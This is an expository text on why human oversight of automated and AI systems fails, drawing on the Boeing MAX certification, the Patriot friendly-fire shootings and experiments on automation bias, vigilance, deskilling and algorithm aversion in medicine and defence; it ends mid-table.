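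Choosing the wrong measure can do more damage than labelling data incorrectly. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that selected US patients for extra care. Its developers had used the cost of past treatment, which is easy to obtain, as a measure of how ill people were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The developers needed to compare the algorithm's choices with a separate measure of illness, because more accurate cost records would not have helped.

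A buyer has reason to be suspicious of a dataset that has one label per example and no record of disagreement between labellers. A second group of labellers can relabel a random sample without seeing the first group's answers, which gives the buyer at least a rough estimate of the error rate.

### Developers who design for themselves

Developers choose the algorithm, its settings and what the user sees. Cummings reports that designers of machine-learning systems make at least ten significant subjective decisions that can affect a model's quality, and that there is no accepted practice for evaluating these decisions.

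When designers have to guess how users will behave, they often start from how they would behave themselves. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing an advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of others would also agree, while those who refused estimated 33 per cent.

The delivery company UPS may have run into this problem with software that tells drivers which route to take. *We're Not Done Yet*, by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, recounts that drivers first rejected the suggestions because they thought they knew better. The developers presumably knew why an odd-looking route was efficient, but the drivers weren't told. The software did better once UPS added explanations for some of its routes.

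An interface can also present a guess as a fact. If it flags a case without showing an error rate, the person checking has little reason to doubt the flag. British immigration officials used voice recognition to look for fraud in English tests, such as people sitting the test for somebody else. According to MITRE, the government didn't understand how often the software was wrong, and undertrained employees checked the recordings it flagged. The government cancelled thousands of visas and deported some people in error.

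The obvious correction, displaying a confidence score or an explanation, can also mislead users. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) reviews research in which people trusted a system more because it offered an explanation, without examining its content. The developer therefore has to watch people unfamiliar with the interface use it, including on cases where the system is wrong. If the team keeps attributing their mistakes to poor user training, it is probably still designing the interface for itself.

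### Testers who find what they expect

Testers know what the system is supposed to do and often believe it mostly works. This makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how well people check an AI they know is right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the study, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received a list GPT-4 had written of things to check. GPT-4 answered 75 per cent of the questions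 correctly.

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They were 74 per cent accurate, or 73 per cent with the list, which was no better than if they had accepted every answer without reading it. The second wave of participants showed the same pattern, even though they could earn a $15 bonus for most correct answers.

Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. Some questions were hard enough that honest research could turn up misleading evidence, and participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. They were also not professional testers, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, they had more time per item than many reviewers get, and writing down their own view first was not enough to protect them.

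A further ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were 73 per cent accurate. An independent answer is more useful than one formed after seeing the machine's, even if it is no more accurate. If a person is right 73 per cent of the time, the AI is right 75 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 61.5 per cent of two-choice questions, and their shared answer will be right in 89 per cent of those cases. Their disagreements will include 73 per cent of the AI's errors, so a second reviewer knows which questions to check. In practice, some questions are hard for both people and machines, which makes the gain smaller. Testers can get part of this benefit by working out the correct result before they look at the system's.

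Bias also affects which scenarios people test. To check how pilots would handle MCAS, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger it. According to the NTSB, the real fault also made the control column shake and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews had to deal with several problems at once, with no indication of which mattered most, while the simulator pilots had a single clear problem. Boeing told investigators that it was testing the response to the stabiliser's movement, whatever the cause.

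If a system passes nearly every test the first time, it may be good, or its builders may have chosen tests it could handle. An outsider can tell which by comparing the test scenarios with the hazard list and with accident reports on similar systems. Each test should begin with the original failure, such as a broken sensor, and let all its effects reach the operator.

Schedule pressure makes it harder to add difficult tests. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure identified several occasions when the desire to limit costs and stay on schedule put safety at risk. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure". A manager can watch for tests being dropped from the plan, or pass marks being lowered, as the release date approaches.

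The people who operate a system during testing may also be more skilled than its eventual users. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), from the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, explains that development test pilots have typically graduated from a test pilot school and flown many types of aircraft. Airline pilots are generally the closest match to the eventual users. An expert's success is therefore weak evidence that ordinary users will succeed, but it is a serious warning when an expert fails. Boeing's 10-second result should have counted for more because it came from a test pilot.

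### Trust carried over from an earlier success

Buyers and regulators usually know the manufacturer, and they may have used an earlier version of the system for years. Christianson and colleagues write that Boeing trusted the MAX's software partly because its previous flight-control systems had been reliable. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that aviation's good safety record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. Two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head was still telling foreign regulators about 90 million flights with one death, but almost all of those flights were on aircraft without MCAS.

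The FAA also left more and more of the checking to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegation makes sense because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and regulators have limited staff, but the committee concluded that the FAA had delegated some tasks it should have kept.

Buyers of AI may not be able to check a system for bias. MITRE notes that vendors usually keep their training and validation methods private unless the contract requires disclosure. Some government agencies have given a vendor all their data and forgotten to keep any for their own testing.

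In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues independently tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at the University of Michigan. Hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted the model, which was made by the software company Epic. The researchers measured how often it ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

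An approver can set aside all evidence about earlier versions, other sites and other tasks to avoid trusting a system for results it hasn't shown in its current version and intended use. This may leave only a few demonstrations. The excluded evidence still has some value, but the supplier should have to show that nothing important has changed.

### The Patriot's reputation and the 2003 shootings

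The Patriot is a US system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Razin and Alexander, who work on defence testing, use its history as an example of misplaced trust. The Army knew its automatic mode had problems against aircraft but decided it was suitable against missiles, with people supervising. Safety then depended on the system telling missiles from aircraft, and on the crew noticing its mistakes.

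The Patriot missile system became famous in the Gulf War of 1991, but the evidence for its success was much weaker than its reputation suggested. The Army reported success against most of the Iraqi missiles that Patriots engaged. Congress's auditors concluded in 1992 that the strongest evidence supported a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements, although this doesn't prove that the others failed. One missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot failed to engage it. Razin and Alexander also report repeated close calls with friendly aircraft, citing *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems. The Army and its main contractor went on praising the Patriot, despite an unpublished report that predicted further trouble.

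Testing before the 2003 invasion of Iraq did little to correct this confidence. The tests included a few interceptions of aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. During the invasion, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had not covered. Even if the Patriot had correctly identified 500 simulated aircraft in a row, the rule of three implies that its error rate could still have been up to 0.6 per cent. At that rate, if 20,000 friendly flights had passed within its view, it could have misidentified as many as 120 of them.

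In 2003, Patriot air defence systems intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles they engaged, but they also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent against missiles. More importantly, those interceptions don't measure how well the system avoids shooting down friendly aircraft, which flew more than 2,000 sorties for every missile engaged.

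According to Razin and Alexander, the crews in both shootings had the time and the means to examine the tracks, conclude that these were not missiles and stop the engagement, even after launch. They didn't, because the Army had trained them to trust the system rather than question it when it reported something unusual. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the crew that shot it down had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

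The crews' training and the Patriot's reputation only partly explain what happened. Razin and Alexander stress that many factors contributed and that removing any one of them would have prevented the deaths. Ding (2024) puts more weight on software development, arguing that the choices of senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the accidents. These explanations are compatible. The tests gave the Army little information about how often the system would mistake a friend for an enemy, and the training discouraged crews from finding out for themselves.

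### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

Pre-registration has the best evidence, although most of it comes from medicine. Researchers write down what they will measure and what will count as success before they see any results. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. They found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Recchia and colleagues registered their predictions, including one that people working with an AI would do better than the AI alone, and then had to report that this prediction had failed.

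A system's builder can likewise set a pass mark before testing, with almost no effort. If Boeing had set four seconds as the pass mark before the simulator session, the 10-second response would have been a failed test that somebody had to resolve. But a pass mark can't make up for a badly chosen scenario. Boeing's pilots could have met a four-second limit in a simulator that left out the extra alarms, and the accident would still have been possible.

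Good evidence shows that independent testing finds problems that developers miss or do not report, as it did with the sepsis model. In drug research, too, trials sponsored by manufacturers reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials do. But testers must also be able to act on what they find. Boeing employed the authorised representatives who were supposed to act for the FAA. One raised concerns in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the concerns never reached the FAA and did not lead to adequate changes in the design. An independent team therefore needs its own budget and a direct route to whoever approves the release.

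Red teams, which try to make a system fail, rely more on judgment. They do find faults, as the outside team that attacked Utah's prescription-renewal AI did. It is much less clear how many they miss, because the number they find depends on their skill and time. A red team's failure to find faults is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe.

The case for representative users also rests mostly on judgment, although the reasoning is strong. GAMA presents using them as best practice but admits that recruiting representative pilots can be difficult and expensive. Aviation guidance already called for such pilots but gave no detailed criteria for choosing them, so a manufacturer could follow it with people quite unlike the eventual users. A cheaper compromise is to have experts find the obvious faults early and keep representative users for scenarios where safety depends on the user's response.

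Asking testers to consider the opposite conclusion has mixed experimental support. In another study by Recchia and colleagues, with 192 people and an older AI model, half the participants read arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the AI. They were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. The researchers had not planned the comparison that showed the benefit, so the result needs to be replicated. It is still promising for safety testing, because the tester's job is to find the cases where the AI is wrong.

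## Why operators miss machine errors

The operator of an honestly specified and tested system may still let errors through, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Four mechanisms explain most such failures, and they work over different lengths of time.

| Mechanism | Develops over | What happens to a radiologist who uses scan software |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A single case | Accepts a false flag, or looks less carefully at a scan without one |
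| Declining attention | Minutes to hours | Notices fewer problems late in a long session of watching the software work |
| Loss of situation awareness | As long as the machine is in control | Takes over a queue the software has been running, without knowing who is waiting or why |
| Loss of skill | Months to years | Becomes worse at finding faint bleeds without the software |

A rested radiologist can show automation bias, accepting a machine's wrong output, on the first scan of the day. A break restores operators' attention, but they still lack any skill they have lost and don't know what the machine did in the meantime. Operators also make the opposite error of rejecting correct output.

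### Wrong advice and missing flags

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) defines a commission error as one in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors by showing 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was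 correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

Omission errors can be just as large. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from England's breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Working alone, the typical reader found 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI had missed, but this fell to 39 per cent with the AI switched on. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result supports the worry that an unflagged scan falsely reassures the reader.

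The experiment on torn knee ligaments that Bauer cites used a real AI. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to read the same 200 MRI scans with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. Across 8,000 assisted readings, it led clinicians to correct 833 mistakes and to misread 132 scans they had read correctly without it. Those 132 misreadings made up 45.5 per cent of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with the AI.

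Automation bias can account for nearly half of a team's errors even when the team does much better than its members did alone. Someone designing a check will learn more from how often clinicians gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. In about 560 readings, the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it. With the AI's answer on the screen, the clinician switched to a wrong answer in 132 of those readings, or roughly a quarter.

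Even that figure probably includes some mistakes the AI did not cause. In about 170 readings, both the AI and the unassisted clinician were wrong. When the clinicians read those scans with the AI's wrong answer shown, they got more than a third right. They can't have learned the right answer from the AI, so their answers on hard scans must have varied anyway, and some of the 132 switches could be the same variation, from right to wrong.

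The researchers interviewed 20 clinicians afterwards, and none thought the AI had misled them. One said its mistakes were obvious. An employer therefore can't measure its staff's automation bias by asking them.

Some of this deference has little to do with the advice coming from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. A second human reader who sees the first reader's answer may be as easy to mislead as one who sees the software's answer.

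### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

The 12 wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment came from an otherwise accurate system. Schlicker and colleagues tested a harder case, in which a good system breaks down while people are using it. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians (who work under supervision) and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that they had been told was 96 per cent accurate.

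The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that 90 per cent were right for the first ten recordings, 60 per cent for the next ten, 50 per cent for the third ten and none for the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer matched the AI's. Participants therefore went along with it about 42 per cent of the time.

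After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the AI had changed, 18 (37.5 per cent) said they had noticed.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half had to classify each sound first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's, a method called cognitive forcing. This made no difference overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that it would help people override wrong answers. In the last block, the people who judged first did worse, at 52 per cent compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

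That reversal is surprising and may not be real. Each group had only 24 people, the p-value (0.037) was not far below the usual threshold, and the mismatched pictures could have affected the groups differently. The finding of no overall benefit is better supported.

In the group that judged first, the answers people gave without the AI did not become significantly less accurate from block to block. People often had the right answer and then abandoned it. Their confidence in their first answers fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to blame themselves when they disagreed with the system.

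In the first block, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time and the participants using it were right 81 per cent of the time. In the later blocks, the participants did better than the AI but worse than physicians working without it. The safeguard therefore reduced accuracy while the AI was working and recovered only part of the accuracy lost when it failed.

A real malfunction might be easier to spot, because physicians in a clinic can examine the patient and look at other test results, which these participants couldn't do. It might also be harder, because physicians work under time pressure and an AI that gets worse by a few percentage points over a year gives far fewer clues than one that collapses within 40 recordings.

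### Attention during long monitoring

Participants in the heart-sound experiment had to answer every time. An operator on the loop may do nothing but watch for hours, and people are bad at this even when no machine is advising them.

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. To find out, the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran a classic experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed roughly 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 per cent in the second. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

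The double jumps were easy to see, so the watchers didn't miss them for lack of knowledge or skill. They weren't deferring to anyone either, which is the main difference from automation bias. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a warning about over-trusting the machine won't keep a tired person alert. Lapses in attention can also combine with automation bias, as when a watcher looks away because they trust the machine, then misses the alert that would have justified less trust.

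We can learn little about this mechanism from most experiments on medical AI, because their participants take breaks, finish within an hour or two and know that researchers are studying them. Schlicker and colleagues, for example, offered a break after 20 recordings.

### Losing track while the machine is in control

An attentive operator can still misunderstand what is going on. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People maintain it partly by doing the work, because they can compare the result of each action with what they expected. They no longer make these comparisons when a machine takes over the actions.

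In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on autopilot. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current. Its display showed the change only in a few small letters. For more than 34 hours the officers regularly plotted the ship's position from that unit, and they didn't effectively check it against the ship's separate radio navigation system. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles (27 kilometres) from where they thought it was.

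These officers were awake and working when they saw a buoy on the radar roughly where they expected one. They took it for the buoy that marked their route, but it marked a different hazard. Checking the GPS display more often would only have reinforced their mistake.

Relying on automation can weaken operators' understanding of a situation more than their perception of it. In an experiment published in 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system. Those who had let the system decide knew the basic facts about as well as those who had worked by hand, but they were worse at saying what the facts meant. They also took longer to decide once the system failed. A display that shows all the right numbers may therefore not be enough to prepare an operator to take over.

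### Skill that fades without practice

An operator who has lost situation awareness may need seconds or minutes to regain it. Recovering a lost skill can take much longer, and the operator may not discover the loss until the machine is unavailable.

The best-known evidence in medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Randomised trials show that AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination raises this rate.

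In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI into routine use. According to Sánchez, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. All 19 doctors were experienced. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could have been small or very large.

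A loss of skill is only one possible explanation. Nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients, so the patients examined without AI afterwards may have differed from those examined before, and other things may have changed at the centres between the two periods. Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept the skill but got used to waiting for a highlight, a habit that might disappear after a week without the system. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over years, so this last explanation is quite plausible.

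A later review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (September 2026), calls the evidence inconsistent, contrasting the Polish study with a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. A trial can also miss a loss of skill because of what it measures. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial published in June 2026, counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because Norway's national registry uses that measure. Much of the benefit from AI comes from finding smaller polyps, so a doctor could become worse at finding those without any change in the Norwegian figure.

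Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. Vaishya and Vaish describe a young surgeon who sees the AI's classification of a fracture and its recommended treatment before forming a view. The surgeon may become very good at checking answers without learning to produce one. Vaishya and Vaish base this argument on theories of learning and report no trial of it. If they are right, the pattern would differ from the one in the colonoscopy study, because the damage would appear only when a generation trained with AI had replaced the people trained without it.

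### Rejecting output that was right

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it diving towards them.

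Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good machine output, and false alarms are one common cause. At the University of Michigan, about 88 per cent of alerts from Epic's sepsis model were false, so a doctor who dismissed every alert would usually be right. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes the result as alert fatigue, in which clinicians start to ignore the important alerts along with the rest.

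A visible mistake can have the same effect. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues let some people watch an algorithm make forecasts before they chose between its forecasts and their own. Those who had seen it err were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform them. People seem to forgive a human adviser more readily for an error of the same size.

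Overconfidence also contributes, as it did among Moehring's fact-checkers. A hospital can therefore have a junior doctor who follows every flag and a senior doctor who dismisses too many. Telling both to "trust the system less" would help only the junior doctor.

### An aircraft-spotting test in nine countries

Both errors appear in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), one of the largest experiments on the subject. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using an image with some features hidden. After each answer, most received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly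 tested or still in training.

How people responded to the AI depended on how much they knew about AI in general. Horowitz and Kahn scored this knowledge from a short quiz, people's experience with the technology and how much they had heard about it. People with the lowest scores changed their answer on the AI's advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

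The curve is suggestive, but it shows how often people changed their answers, and some of those changes were correct. A low rate at the top of the scale could mean that knowledgeable people rejected bad advice or that they ignored good advice. Among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI used its advice more accurately. The top of the curve is also based on very few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

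Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the original survey who had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the civilians. They did so in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the civilians' rate was almost the same in both cases.

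Kahn and colleagues think military training may have produced this calibration, although they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who can do a task need less advice than people who are guessing, who have little reason to stick to their first answer. Timing may also have mattered, because the cadets took part three years after the civilians, when chatbots had made AI familiar.

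Neither study tested people in a command post, where operators know the aircraft they are looking for, have other sources of information and would live with the consequences of an error. The experiments show that people with different backgrounds use the same advice differently, which is a reason to test a military system with the people who will operate it.

### What experience, training and accountability change

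Experience helps people catch the machine's errors, mainly because experienced people have a better answer of their own to compare with the machine's. In the knee study, the AI misled each specialist an average of 1.6 times per 200 scans, each trainee 3.1 times, and each doctor from outside the specialty 4.5 times. But the people most prone to automation bias can also benefit most from the machine. Accuracy rose most among the doctors from outside the specialty, from 79 to 95.5 per cent.

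Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found a starker difference between trained clinicians and trainees when 21 clinicians judged cases with software that suggested an autism diagnosis. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had finished their training were right 67 per cent of the time and trainees were never right. However, the percentages imply that the software was wrong in only about ten of the assisted decisions, of which trainees made about four. The result is in the same direction as in the larger studies, but the trainees' score of zero is based on too few decisions to be reliable.

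Training people about AI has not stopped them from missing its errors in the trials so far. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

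The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those with altered advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The altered advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The physicians had chosen to consult the advice and could have used ordinary references instead.

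The trial shows that a large effect remained after a course of this length, which is a problem for any organisation that counts a training certificate as proof of oversight. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because all the participants had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Specific warnings have had similar results. Wang and colleagues showed their clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes, displayed its confidence with each answer and told them not to rely on low-confidence answers. On scans in part of the low-confidence range, the clinicians still made more mistakes with the AI than without it. In chest X-ray research, clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers.

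Feedback about results seems a more promising way to teach people about machine errors, but it can fail when the machine influences which results they see. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as hardly sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The 105 physicians saw the outcome after every patient and still generally trusted the labels. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise it.

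A false label can look accurate because of how people act on it. Suppose 70 per cent of patients recover with a drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. A physician gives the drug to 80 per cent of the patients labelled sensitive to it and to 50 per cent of the others. Then 60 per cent of the first group recover (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20), but only 45 per cent of the second, and the whole difference comes from the physician's choices. To discover this, the physician would have to compare treated patients across the two groups, or give both groups the drug equally often.

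There is some support for making people answerable for their decisions as a way to prevent automation bias. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of software that plans cancer treatment, lists it as one possible method. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues told some students that they would have to justify their accuracy or their overall performance on a simulated flight task. Those students made fewer commission and omission errors than the others. But in a similar 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no difference. The pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

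One likely reason is that professionals already expect to answer for their work, so an extra reminder adds little. If so, the threat of blame under the current rules may improve overseers' checking less than regulators hope. It could also make checking worse if staff decide that agreeing with the machine is the safest way to avoid blame.

### How far the experiments apply to practice

In nearly all of these experiments, the AI made far more errors than a real product would. It was wrong on 30 per cent of the later mammograms and half of the heart sounds. The physicians given altered advice faced errors in half of their cases. Only the knee study used a real system's own mistakes, and that system was wrong on about 9 per cent of readings.

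The high error rate in these experiments exaggerates the total harm. Wrong suggestions lowered inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by about 60 percentage points. If an AI is wrong on 2 per cent of mammograms, the overall loss is about 1.2 points, and good advice on the other 98 per cent might more than make up for it. But a high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate how often people accept each error, because participants who see a dozen mistakes in an afternoon have more chances to become suspicious than a radiologist who sees one a month.

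Machine errors can also be frequent in studies that test a real product. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 examinations, using commercial software that looks for bulges in the brain's arteries. The software made at least one false finding in half of the examinations.

Short sessions also limit what the experiments can show. Ten correct suggestions may create some trust, but they can't reproduce the trust or loss of practice that develops over two years of correct suggestions. Students and residents made up more than three-quarters of the participants in the heart-sound study. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience on their results, but with only 11 experienced physicians, they could easily have missed a difference.

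Some evidence comes from ordinary care, where clinicians have good reason to check the machine because mistakes can harm real patients. Machines that record heart traces have printed automatic interpretations for decades, and they sometimes wrongly report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of such cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs, including blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

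A quarter is also close to the rate at which clinicians in Wang and colleagues' study gave up a correct answer, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing and the match may be a coincidence. Still, trained professionals will probably accept a substantial share of a machine's errors in practice. That share varies so much between tasks that nobody should use a number from one of these experiments in the safety analysis of another system.

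### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People often get worse at checking a machine as the machine gets better. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. A later review that Kahn and colleagues cite also reports more automation bias across studies when the machine is consistently accurate.

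Complacency is part of the explanation, but even a perfectly rational operator would have this problem. Suppose a radiologist is right 90 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the software is also right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be the one who is wrong, so the disagreement is well worth investigating. Now suppose the software is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance that the software is the one in error when they disagree is

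(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

A radiologist who defers to the machine when they disagree will be right about 99 times out of 100. The hospital employed the radiologist to catch the rare error in the remaining case, but to the radiologist that case looks the same as the other 99.

The heart-sound experiment fits this account. Suppose a participant is right 80 per cent of the time and believes the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 per cent. When the two disagree, the participant should think there is only about a one in seven chance that the AI is wrong, so deferring is reasonable in any single case. The number of disagreements should have alerted participants, since it would rise from about two recordings in ten with a working AI to about eight in ten in the last block. Few people keep such a count in their heads, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals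 and developers are better placed to detect this kind of failure by tracking many cases at once.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target, much as a security officer searches an X-ray of a bag. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did, largely because they gave up searching sooner. An operator looking for the errors of a very good machine is also searching for rare targets.

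The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. Developers tend to fix the obvious mistakes first, because users report those. A larger share of the remaining errors will then be ones that confuse people too, such as a faint bleed on a scan or a convincing but invented reference.

A more accurate machine can make the pair safer even if the operator catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the machine's error rate falls from 4 to 1 per cent, and the share of errors the operator catches falls from 50 to 20 per cent. In 10,000 cases, the number of uncaught errors drops from 200 to 80. But someone who assumed the operator would still catch half would expect only 50, which is more than a third too low.

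## Designing the operator's role and the handover

Designers can't remove these weaknesses, but they can give the operator a job that depends less on overcoming them. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides that job into monitoring and intervention. To monitor the system, the operator needs information that they can obtain, notice and understand. They can intervene only if they are able to act and the action will still help. These requirements apply to the head-scan software as follows.

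| What the operator needs | How a product could provide it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
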